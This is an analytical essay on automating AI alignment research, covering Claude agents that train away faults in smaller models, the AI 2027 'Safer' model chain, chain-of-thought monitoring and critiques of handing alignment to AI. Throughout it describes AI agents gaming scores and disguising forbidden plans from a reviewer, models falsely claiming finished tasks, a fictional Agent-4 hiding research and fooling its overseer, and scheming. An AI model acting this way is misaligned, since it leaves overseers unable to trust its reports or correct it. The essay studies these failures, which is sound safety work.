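The agents preferred runs that used little compute, but several formulas often fit the results equally well. In one task, an agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro had to predict the errors of 22 groups of image models. It collected every available result for four groups that needed little compute but only two early results for each of 14 others, then assumed that all the groups improved at the same rate. Its R² was −10.8, and those 14 groups accounted for 96% of the squared error. A few larger runs in those groups could have revealed that the assumption was false. The Qwen experiments have a similar weakness, since searching for methods on small models saves compute but cannot establish whether a method depends on the models' size.

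Results on small models can also mislead because small models are harder to tune. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, looked for a scaling law in models of 4 to 34 million weights. They found an accurate one when they tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size, but could not find one with 4 or 16. As models grew from 4 million to 134 million weights, the share of settings that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% to 28.1%. A method could therefore outperform others on small models because someone tuned it better, and lose most of its advantage on a larger one. It isn't known whether this affected the agents' methods, which involved fine-tuning much larger models than these.

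### Why a law for loss doesn't predict safety

Even a perfect law of this kind would predict only the loss. The formula includes the size of the model and the amount of data, but it has no term for post-training rewards, such as the thumbs-up ratings that helped make GPT-4o flatter its users or the reward that favoured goblins. A lower loss also doesn't mean better conduct, because a model that predicts text well has to predict both a swindler's letters and an honest accountant's.

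In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) rely on an earlier finding that models pre-trained on the same data have the same capabilities when they have the same loss. But it is often hard to predict how a particular ability will change as the loss falls. They re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On others, performance jumped suddenly, got worse or followed no clear trend.

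Part of the difficulty is that the loss averages over every token, so it can hide changes on the few that matter for a task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts performance from the errors on individual tokens. It did 44% better than the usual curves across 66 tasks. But a neural network would be harder for people to learn from than a formula with five constants.

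Developers could fit a curve directly to a measure of safety, such as how often models of different sizes deceive a grader. This would work only if the small models sometimes did so. If every model up to 10 billion weights deceives its grader in 0% of tests, the best-fitting curve predicts 0% at every size, including the size at which models first become able to deceive it.

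## A weaker Claude model designs alignment training for a stronger one

Developers often know which faults a model has and have tests that measure them. They can then ask an AI helper to reduce those faults without weakening the model, which is a narrower job than finding new scientific methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude agents this job on small open models. They then had one Claude model do the same for a slightly stronger one.

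### Ten faults and one score

The study, which Anthropic published in August 2026, covers ten faults. The researchers chose one model with 2 to 7 billion weights for each fault and later repeated the agents' method on a larger model.

| Fault | What the model does | Safety gap closed | Size of the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Pursues a stand-in for the goal instead of what the user wants | 96% | 2 times |
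| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% | 3.7 times |
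| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2 times |

The safety gap is the distance between a model's starting score on a benchmark and a perfect score of 1. The share that a method closes is

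c = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a model resists 40% of jailbreaks before training and 70% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results:

S = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 43%, although the ordinary average is 63%. A method that makes no progress on one of the benchmarks scores zero.

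This strictness mattered. When Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on only one prompt injection benchmark, the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% on a second prompt injection benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where it made the model worse.

### How the agents worked

Four agents first surveyed the published research on a fault. Five more, built on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a method and wrote a short paper explaining why it should work. An AI monitor checked the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program returned the scores. The agents shared their results on a forum. They could not edit a paper after seeing its result, which stopped them from inventing a reason to fit the score.

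The monitor rejected any method that used benchmark questions, or answers written by the agent or a more capable model. Without this rule, an agent could have written good answers for the small model to copy. Most methods instead used the small model's own answers, either filtered or generated under better conditions.

The researchers also discarded methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. Anthropic's summary says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but an appendix to the full study reports that scores for following instructions fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check used only 200 prompts, so it could not reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

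### Held-out tests and larger models

For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a held-out benchmark. The gains persisted when the researchers applied their selected methods to the larger models, four of which also came from a different model family. This is better evidence that the methods carry over to other models than most of the experiments so far provide, although the largest of these models had only 14 billion weights.

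A further test used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI system invents difficult situations and talks to the model, and a judge rates the model's worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. The methods helped with almost every fault, but by very different amounts. In three-turn conversations, the prompt injection method lowered the rating from 8.7 to 2.1, 86% of the way to the safest score. The deception method lowered it from 7.5 to 5.7, only 28% of the way, though it had closed 82% of the gap on its benchmarks.

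In this audit, a method from the middle of the deception rankings did as well as the winner, with a rating of 5.4. The agents may have spent the second half of their search improving benchmark scores without making the model any more honest. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of two faults, so they leave open whether the benefit levels off.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

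Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea for a training method, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Anthropic does not call this a direct comparison, because the people never saw how their ideas scored and could not revise them. The agents revised theirs constantly, and the reported result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, a selection that raises the score by chance alone. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. One poorly chosen setting could make an idea fail this way, and the person who proposed it might have corrected the setting after one trial.

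On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people 20%. The 85% is the average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is the average of all the human ideas. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one. The best human idea therefore closed between 62% and 71% of the gap, depending on whether Anthropic means per cent or percentage points.

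That idea and the agents' winning method also had the same core, which was training the model to answer a question asked under pressure as it would without the pressure. At least for deception, the agents seem to have been better mainly at working out the details.

Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference across 30 runs with one and 30 without. The agents may still have needed human ideas, since every run began with a survey of research published by people.

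### Sonnet 5 and the early Opus 4.8 checkpoint

In all these experiments, a strong model worked on much weaker ones. Developers of safer successors need a weaker model to work on a stronger one, so the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is slightly stronger, scoring 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general ability, compared with 156 for Sonnet 5.

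Sonnet 5 had to reduce ten faults at once, as measured by a Petri audit. To keep the experiment quick, the researchers let it create training data but not change the training procedure. They rejected any solution that significantly worsened one of the faults, or that made the trained model more likely to refuse harmless requests or to recognise that it was being tested.

The check on refusals probably mattered a great deal. In a similar week-long experiment on an open model with 32 billion weights, the highest-scoring attempt reached 48%, but the researchers rejected it because the model had started refusing harmless requests. The best acceptable attempt reached only 22%. Of the 73 rejected attempts, 69 had the same problem.

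In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the safety gap, while the released Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5's best solution used only about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets. This is a much better result on a commercial model than that of the agents' earlier method, which made no measurable difference to Sonnet 4.

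The early checkpoint had already received some supervised training with data relevant to alignment, but not most of what Anthropic normally adds. Sonnet 5 was therefore reducing faults that Anthropic already knew how to reduce, whereas a developer of a new model may face faults that nobody knows how to fix.

The comparison with 72% also favors Sonnet 5, because the model used the audit's scores to choose its best solution and the reported 65% comes from the same audit. Chen and colleagues do not report a held-out test for this experiment. Their prompt injection experiment shows why a second test would be worthwhile, even though an audit that generates its own conversations is harder to exploit than a single fixed benchmark.

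The audit may also have left out some of the faults that matter most in a powerful agent. The study refers readers to an appendix for the audit's details, and the ten faults listed there differ from those in the main experiment. They include deception, sycophancy and help with harmful acts, but not power seeking, reward hacking or prompt injection.

Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. The research paper instead compares it with two published procedures for open models, which used about 300,000 and 1.4 million preference pairs, or 125 and 580 times as many examples as the solution did. None of these comparisons is between equivalent tasks, because ordinary post-training has to teach a model far more than how to avoid ten faults.

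### Whether anyone learned why the training worked

The agents mostly refined methods that were already popular. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique published in 2023. Chen and colleagues repeated the search on the same small model with different restrictions to find out which part of the improvement came from the training data and which from the training procedure.

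| What the agents could change | Best share of the sycophancy gap closed |
|---|---|
| Only the data, using public datasets | 6.0% |
| Only the data, including new examples | 4.5% |
| The data, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Anything | 26.4% |

In self-distillation, a model learns to imitate a frozen copy of itself. Suppose a user says, "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney. What is it?" The frozen copy sees only the question, and gives "Canberra" a probability of 90% and "Sydney" 8%. The model in training sees the user's opinion as well, and learns to give the same probabilities. One version of the method minimises

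L = Σₜ KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ)

where pₜ is the frozen copy's set of probabilities for token t and qₜ is that of the model in training. KL measures how far the two sets differ, and is zero when they match. Ordinary fine-tuning would show the model only the word "Canberra". Self-distillation also shows it how confident to be, which may be why it worked better.

The best method also steered the frozen copy away from sycophancy, which gave the other model a better example to follow.

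People can learn from this experiment that the procedure mattered much more than the data for one fault in one small model. The experiment does not explain how training made the model sycophantic or why imitation reduces the sycophancy. The researchers ran each restricted search only once and did not run a held-out test on the results. Even the best method mostly improved one benchmark. It closed 68% of the gap on feedback about users' work and 33% on judging users' conduct, so an overall score of 26% implies less than 10% on the third benchmark.

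The lesson is also hard to reconcile with the Opus experiment. Changing only the data achieved almost nothing on the small model, yet Sonnet 5 changed only the data and closed 65% of the gap. A more capable model may generalise better from a few examples, or the faults in the audit may have been easier to correct. The fixed procedure for Opus may also have differed from the one in the small-model experiment. A prediction for Opus based on the small model would probably have been wrong, and no published experiment shows why the two results differed.

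The agents' own papers also contain explanations, and some are specific enough to test. The winning deception method used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one included a true statement and the other a false one. The agent reasoned that this would make the model check whether a statement was true, since a model that contradicted everything would fail on the true ones. Chen and colleagues could have tested this by retraining without the true statements, but they report no such test, and the method's high score alone doesn't confirm the agent's reasoning.

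### Cheating, and faults without a benchmark

Claude Sonnet 5 scanned the 1,601 records of the agents' work for signs of cheating. Opus 4.8 then reviewed the suspicious ones in full and confirmed cheating in 39. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In other cases, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to mislead the reviewer. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three for its fault, and none became a reported method.

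The true number could be higher, because Opus 4.8 reviewed only the records that Sonnet 5 had flagged. The agents it judged were also built on Opus 4.8, so it may share their blind spots. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

A more basic limit is that the agents need a score to raise, and faults without a benchmark don't give them one. Some faults are too rare to measure, and others may first appear in a more capable model. Chen and colleagues suggest training an AI system on past generations of models to predict which faults the next generation will have. If this worked, developers would have a forecast of a model's faults before training it, but it is still only a proposal.

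The researchers also did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is a serious gap for anyone building a successor, because later rewards can introduce new habits, as they did with OpenAI's goblins and Anthropic's faulty environments.

The wording of the study became more cautious after publication. The revised title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, omits the word "reliably". The revised abstract says the methods "largely" preserve general capability, a qualification the original lacked, and describes the human proposals as "one-shot". The original introduction argues that this work is comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible person, determines whether a fix works. But people still choose the benchmarks, and AI systems grade many of the answers.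 If both overlook the same error, developers could become confident that an unsafe model is safe, as Bowkis and colleagues fear.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

People might read every training example a helper produces and still miss some of what a model learns from them. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another model on the numbers, which contained no references to cats. The second model sometimes picked up the obsession and gave answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

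Cloud and colleagues found the effect when both models came from the same base model, but generally not when they came from different ones. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and a small change Δ to the teacher's weights gives it a trait. Let the matrix J describe how the numbers a model produces respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by JΔ. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the trait is

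Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the trait affects the numbers at all. A student that copies the numbers therefore moves at least slightly towards the trait. If the student has a different base model, its weights are arranged differently, and Δ no longer corresponds to the same trait.

The calculation doesn't show whether the movement will be large enough to notice. Researchers have reported the effect in GPT-4o, models in the GPT-4.1 class, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model through a small add-on. If that is right, developers might avoid the effect by training all the weights.

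The rule against using the agents' own answers partly protected the small models from picking up Claude's traits. But most of the methods trained a model on its own output, so the model producing the training data and the model learning from it shared the same base. When an agent steers or prompts a copy of the model to be more honest, the copy may acquire other traits, and its answers could pass these on without mentioning them. The study did not test for this.

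The risk in the Opus experiment is harder to judge. A helper has less opportunity to pass on a trait through simple templates and public datasets than through long answers. Anthropic does not say whether Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 share a base model. Developers could measure the risk by giving two copies of the helper different harmless preferences, such as one for owls and one for foxes, and having each produce training data. They would then train a copy of the stronger model on each set of data and ask both copies about their favourite animals.

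## The AI 2027 plan for a chain of safer models

Sonnet 5's work on an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8 was a single step from a weaker model to a stronger one. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional account of the next few years of AI, describes a series of such steps. In one of its two endings, each model helps people build a more capable successor, until the newest far exceeds any person in every field.

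Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his four co-authors published the scenario in April 2025. They say this "slowdown" ending is their best guess at how developers might muddle through, but that it makes optimistic technical assumptions and is not a recommendation. They think several companies, notably Anthropic and OpenAI, nevertheless seem to be aiming for something like it.

### From Safer-1 to Safer-4

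In the AI 2027 story, a company called OpenBrain discovers that its best model, Agent-4, has been hiding research results so it could use them to build a successor that would serve its own aims. People couldn't read Agent-4's thoughts because it reasoned in internal numbers instead of words. OpenBrain shuts it down and starts again with a more cautious procedure.

1. Train a model, Safer-1, that reasons in plain English, and never reward the reasoning for looking good. Safer-1 still has the wrong goals, because most of its training resembles Agent-4's, but people can see what it is planning.
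2. Try out different training environments and read the resulting models' reasoning to find out which of the company's written principles took hold.
3. Use those lessons to train Safer-2, which has the same architecture (internal design) as Safer-1 but the intended goals.
4. With Safer-2's help, train Safer-3, a much more capable model with an architecture closer to Agent-4's. People can't follow its thoughts, but Safer-2 can.
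5. Repeat the fourth step, with each model overseeing the next.

| Model | Date in the story | Can people read its reasoning? | Does it have the intended goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer-1 | October 2027 | Yes | No |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | Yes | Yes |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | No | The evidence satisfies the researchers |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | No | The researchers disagree |

In the AI 2027 plan, AI systems do all the coding and most of the thinking. Hundreds of human researchers read and argue about the reports because they don't fully trust the AI systems.

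People learn most about training in the second step. Suppose the invented bookkeeping company trains two copies of its assistant, rewarding one for accurate accounts and the other for accounts that pass a random audit. Both copies now give false assurances in only 1% of tests, but the first writes in its reasoning that the client needs the true total, while the second writes that somebody may check this one. From this reasoning, the company can predict that the second copy will go back to giving false assurances on work that nobody could audit. It could not have predicted this from the test scores alone.

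The chain works only if written reasoning reveals why a model behaves as it does, what people learn from one architecture applies to another, and Safer-2's account of Safer-3 is correct.

### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

A model's chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what determines the model's answer. A model, like a person, can write a clear and sensible argument that had little to do with its choice.

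There is good evidence that the chains of thought of today's models often contain real information about their behaviour. *AI 2027* cites a training run in which OpenAI's models cheated the grading system, and OpenAI caught them partly because they had written "let's hack". Models' written reasoning also revealed misbehaviour in OpenAI's persona study and in Anthropic's alignment experiments. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch for this reason.

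But in September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, had become harder to monitor. The plan requires Safer-1 and Safer-2 to be much more capable than Astra while their reasoning stays easy to read. A developer can't assume that reasoning will stay readable without special effort, though one model's results don't establish a trend and OpenBrain deliberately designs its models to be readable.

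That effort would also slow down AI research. In the story, Agent-4 can speed up research 70-fold and Safer-1 only 20-fold, so work that takes Agent-4 two weeks takes Safer-1 seven weeks. As a result, OpenBrain loses its lead over a Chinese rival. A company that is less worried, or further behind, might not accept the slowdown.

Readable reasoning may also reveal a fault without showing its cause, as with Claude Mythos 5's belief that the systems it attacked were simulated. OpenBrain's method is better suited to finding causes because OpenBrain changes the training environments and compares the results, much as Anthropic did when it trained a model on environments that allowed cheating.

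Trying many environments creates a subtler problem. AI 2027 explains in a note that OpenBrain has to train many misaligned models before it gets Safer-2, and that it recognises each failure by reading the model's thoughts. The researchers don't train the reasoning to look good, but they keep going until they get a model whose reasoning looks good.

Suppose one attempt in ten produces a model with the intended goals, and reading the models' reasoning exposes 95% of those with the wrong goals. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 models have the right goals and 900 have the wrong ones, of which 45 pass inspection. If all the good models pass, 45 of the 145 models that pass, or 31%, have the wrong goals. The company would do better to understand why its changes worked, so that models with the right goals became common, than to keep trying until one model passed. It could also keep a held-out test.

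### Whether the lessons apply to a new architecture

Safer-2 has the same architecture as Safer-1, so the researchers have some reason to expect what they learned from Safer-1 to carry over. Safer-3 has a different architecture, and the researchers can no longer repeat the second step by reading its thoughts.

Some lessons should carry over better than others. *AI 2027* suggests how training on long, difficult tasks might gradually spoil a model that started out honest. The model might come to think that a convenient turn of phrase doesn't count as dishonest. Or it might start gathering resources to be helpful and end up wanting them for their own sake. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that such accounts are speculative. But if OpenBrain found this pattern in Safer-1, the cause would be what the tasks rewarded, and the same rewards could spoil a model of any design. By contrast, a finding that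 certain words in Safer-1's reasoning usually precede a lie would be useless for a model that doesn't reason in words.

In the experiments described earlier, some of the methods that Anthropic's agents found on small models still worked on larger ones, but one failed on Sonnet 4. None of those experiments involved a change as large as the one from Safer-2 to Safer-3.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives another reason for caution, which concerns inner alignment, the problem of getting a model to have the goals its developers meant to train into it. In early 2024, its author listed several ways this could become very difficult. Larger models might become misaligned from pre-training alone, which the author gave a 5–10% chance of being catastrophic. Reinforcement learning might accidentally favour malicious characters (10–15%). Rewarding results on long tasks that affect the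 world might also favour agents with the wrong goals. About two years later, the author thinks developers have encountered the inner alignment problem but not yet the reasons to expect it to be hard. If so, even a full understanding of today's models could leave developers unprepared for later ones.

OpenBrain could at least test its understanding by predicting how each change in training would affect a small version of Safer-3. The scenario includes no such test and leaves about a month between Safer-2 and Safer-3.

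### Whether people can trust Safer-2's account

From Safer-3 onwards, people depend on one AI system to tell them what another is thinking. *AI 2027* assumes that Safer-2 can read Safer-3's thinking, but the main text gives no argument for this.

The scenario itself gives a reason to doubt this plan, because OpenBrain had tried using Agent-3 to oversee Agent-4 before the slowdown and failed. Agent-4's internal language was as foreign to Agent-3 as Agent-3's was to people. Agent-3 also tested Agent-4 on tasks that were shorter and simpler than its real work, so Agent-4 could tell when it was being tested. Safer-2 has one clear advantage over Agent-3 because it has the intended goals and wants to give people an accurate picture, but it could still misinterpret the model it is examining.

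People can partly check Safer-2's honesty by reading its reasoning while it examines Safer-3. If Safer-2 notices a warning sign but leaves it out of its report, comparing the report with the reasoning should reveal the omission. People have no similar check on Safer-2's competence. When it writes that a pattern in Safer-3 represents concern for the user, its reasoning shows that it believes this, but it could still be wrong. The fine-tuned models that described their own changes had the same weakness.

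In one promising check on Agent-4, OpenBrain isolates frozen copies of the model from different weeks and asks each the same detailed questions about its earlier research. The copies contradict one another, which exposes the lie. This check works well against improvised lies. But if copies of an honest model all misread Safer-3 in the same way, they would agree, and their agreement could make people more confident in the mistake.

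A better test would be to have Safer-2 predict what Safer-3 will do in a thousand new situations, then run Safer-3 and count how many predictions were right. People could also train known faults into copies of Safer-3 and check whether Safer-2 finds them. Neither test covers situations in which Safer-3 has real power, and planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

Small risks add up along the chain. If each account has a 95% chance of being right, given that all the earlier ones were, then the chance that ten in a row are right is

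0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

In the story, by the time of Safer-4, AI systems have written most of the tests and most of the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe to use. The AI systems tutor the staff, who still fall further behind. Safer-3 thinks that a slower pace could reduce the risk of losing control of its successors, but the President chooses to race China instead.

### The argument for handing over the research

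Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic and previously helped lead such work at OpenAI, argues that people don't have to make a superintelligent system safe by themselves. They only have to build an AI researcher they can trust that is about as good as they are. It can then work on the next system.

This makes the human part of the job much smaller. In *AI 2027*'s terms, people would have to get as far as Safer-2, whose work they can still follow, and wouldn't need a theory that covers Safer-4. They could also copy an AI researcher they trusted. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says that even a decade would probably be too short for human researchers alone. With a billion aligned AI researchers of human ability, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, he thinks a few years could plausibly be enough.

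The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related argument in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*. He describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI systems help to build still more capable ones. In the other, AI systems improve safety research, which lets people make use of more capable systems. Carlsmith says that the safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or restrain it at every stage. If companies use huge amounts of fast AI labour to improve capabilities while safety researchers work by hand, the researchers will almost certainly fall behind. On his argument, AI labour could either speed up the safety work or help people slow everything else down.

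In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith also thinks that people could judge much of the work, because a lot of alignment research looks like ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He is less confident about conceptual research, where people can often check a claim only by thinking about it. But he expects automating the empirical work to help a great deal with automating the rest.

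A reply under *Can we safely automate alignment research* objects that the capability and alignment loops don't get equally good feedback. Developers can ultimately measure capabilities by revenue or by the world's output of chips and electricity, whereas only fallible people can judge alignment. A company can also recover from a failed attempt to make a model more capable, but perhaps not from a failed attempt to make one safe. If capability research is inherently easier to automate, no amount of effort on automating alignment research will remove the difference.

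### Which parts of the work have a checkable result

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) sorts the tasks that AI systems might take over by type. Empirical research involves designing and running experiments once somebody has decided what to measure. Conceptual research involves working out what alignment means, how to achieve it and how to measure it. Direct work is the engineering that makes a particular system more aligned, such as auditing its training environments or supervising it during training.

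| Type of work | Example from the AI 2027 plan | How people could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Train a model in 50 environments and compare the results | Repeat the experiment |
| Conceptual | Decide whether a line of reasoning shows real honesty | Argue about it, with no agreed test |
| Direct | Build the environments that produce Safer-2 | Measure the finished model, if the measure is sound |

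Nearly all the successes described earlier belong in the first row, or in the third row with a measure that people supplied. Cotton-Barratt expects AI systems to become good at empirical work anyway, because it requires almost the same skills as capabilities research. He therefore sees little need to speed this up, and thinks people should work on better measures for the agents to aim at. He counts designing measures as conceptual research, even though it is often the hardest part of an experiment.

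Automating conceptual research is harder because there is no reliable signal of progress. Cotton-Barratt thinks that automating it well would more or less solve the alignment problem, since the resulting systems could prepare everything else. Until then, he sees empirical and direct work mainly as ways to keep systems safe enough to avoid catastrophe. Direct work might happen to produce a completely safe model, but it would be hard to be very confident that it had. The methods could also stop working with any new generation of models.

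He also describes how measuring could do harm. Developers might be better at building a training process that produces good models than at telling whether a model is good. If they chose whichever process scored best, they could get a worse model than if they had followed their own judgement. OpenBrain could face this choice with Safer-2 if the environment its researchers understand best isn't the one that produces the most reassuring chains of thought.

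In its most extreme form, direct work would let a model take part in its own training, reflecting on each change and accepting those that made it more aligned. Cotton-Barratt compares this to meditation rather than to performing surgery on one's own brain. This approach might make very good use of the model's abilities, but people would have to be confident that the model was honest enough at the start and cared enough about being aligned. They also might not learn anything about training from the result.

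### Errors that pass every review

Bowkis and colleagues analyse a plan much like the one in *AI 2027*. Agent N and its human colleagues do research on Agent N+1, then estimate the probability that it is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). If that probability is high enough, Agent N+1 joins them in assessing Agent N+2. Their version has to start with an agent that isn't scheming, while OpenBrain starts with a misaligned Safer-1 and relies on being able to read its thoughts.

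Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage the research, the plan could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong. Much of the work consists of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and which people judge wrongly in systematic ways. One example is deciding what an honesty test implies about a much more capable model. Not all fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise. The rules for recognising a bus in a photograph are hard to write down, but anybody can check the answer.

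People also make mistakes on such tasks when they work without AI. Most physicists in the nineteenth century believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a new theory changed their minds. Scientists correct such errors by repeatedly testing ideas and discarding the ones that fail. Developers may not get the chance to correct a mistaken safety assessment if they discover the mistake only by releasing a dangerous system.

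The mistakes could be harder to spot when AI agents do the research. An agent might give a file a name that reveals it is a test. Few human researchers would do this, and few reviewers would think to look for it. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers may have to hurry. Models already misreport their results when a task is too hard. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

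Even correct papers can together lead to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave, perhaps a version of the persona theory described earlier.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose people start out thinking that scheming is as likely as not, and each paper reports a result that is r times as likely if the agent isn't scheming. There is also a chance w that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the results would look just as good whether or not the agent was scheming. After n such papers, the odds that it is scheming are

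odds = (1 − w)/rⁿ + w

With r = 2, ten papers and no doubt about the theory, the odds are 1 to 1,024, or about 0.1%. If the theory has a 20% chance of being wrong (w = 0.2), the odds are about 0.2 to 1, or about 17%. One experiment that didn't depend on the theory would be more useful than ninety more papers based on it, which would hardly change the probability because the odds can never fall below w.

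Since rewarding agents for human approval would not remove these errors, Bowkis and colleagues consider two other ways to train them. Developers could train agents on related tasks with known answers, such as predicting the results of honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over. But to know whether it did, they would have to understand how training generalises, which is one of the things they want the agents to explain. Developers could also divide a hard judgement into smaller questions, but some of these would still need judgement, and current methods don't deal well with answers that share the same sources of error.

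One of their research proposals would help people directly. An agent would condense a large body of research into a few new papers, and a second agent would use only those papers to predict the original research's conclusions. The accuracy of these predictions would measure the quality of the summary. People could then study a few papers closely instead of skimming thousands. However, the Diplomacy experiment showed that material that helps an AI reader doesn't always help a person.

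Carlsmith's view of ordinary science is a partial reply to Bowkis and colleagues. Many alignment experiments can be repeated, and a developer can still catch and correct the failures of models weaker than people. The incidents of 2026 were serious, but companies survived them and changed their training. When asked in the interview why developers couldn't just carry on like this, Kokotajlo answered that a capable model might realise its goals were wrong and hide them until it no longer needed to, so the most important failures would not show up in time.

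### Asking an AI to solve alignment

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject the whole approach in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that an AI able to work out how to align a superintelligence would be too capable to trust. They accept that weaker systems might help researchers read other models' internals, but say that researchers who found the wrong goals in a model still wouldn't know how to give it the right ones.

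The second step of the AI 2027 plan addresses this last objection, at least in principle. OpenBrain reads a model's goals, changes the training and reads the goals again. This could work if the reading is accurate and some available change produces the right goals. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers have the understanding needed to find such a change. Experiments on today's models can't settle whether developers will have that understanding for much more capable models.

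Leike replies to the dilemma by arguing that no single AI has to solve the entire problem, since an AI with the ability of a human researcher could improve the next model a little, and that model could do the same for the one after it. Whether this works depends on how difficult the small steps are. If a human-level researcher can make real progress, many fast copies of it should make much more. But if progress requires an idea that human-level researchers keep missing, a billion copies of one model may all miss it, and people would have trouble telling a correct proposal from a persuasive one. Experts already disagree about such proposals, and Kokotajlo and colleagues remark that it has long been easy to find at least one expert who will call almost any approach safe.

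### What "Plan A" changes

In July 2026, many of the same people published AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that they do recommend. Subtitled "Plan A", it describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. By comparison, the chain in *AI 2027* runs from Safer-1 to Safer-4 in about six months.

Plan A still relies on AI systems to do much of the alignment research, but gives people far more time to check them. OpenBrain's researchers wanted more time before Safer-4 but didn't get it. Kokotajlo expects that developers will need to stop and reassess several times, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different architecture. In Plan A, countries pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems outperform top human experts, and can extend the pause indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment.

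The plan would also let more people study how training works. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports Kokotajlo's view that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". Outside researchers could then examine training methods and repeat experiments on their own models. This would help with the shared assumptions that worry Bowkis and colleagues, because groups with different theories and AI systems would be less likely to make the same mistake.

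More time and openness would not make Safer-3's thoughts readable to people. At some point Plan A also hands most of the remaining problems to AI systems. One *AI 2040* author writes in an Alignment Forum discussion that this is basically the right move if the systems are good enough at philosophy. The author agrees that making them good enough may be very difficult and may not happen by default, and regrets not having thought and written about it more carefully. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, this is conceptual research, which has no reliable test.

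The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Kokotajlo estimates a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if governments do adopt it. He thinks alignment can probably be solved if governments carry out the plan very well, but he doesn't expect people to solve it in time.
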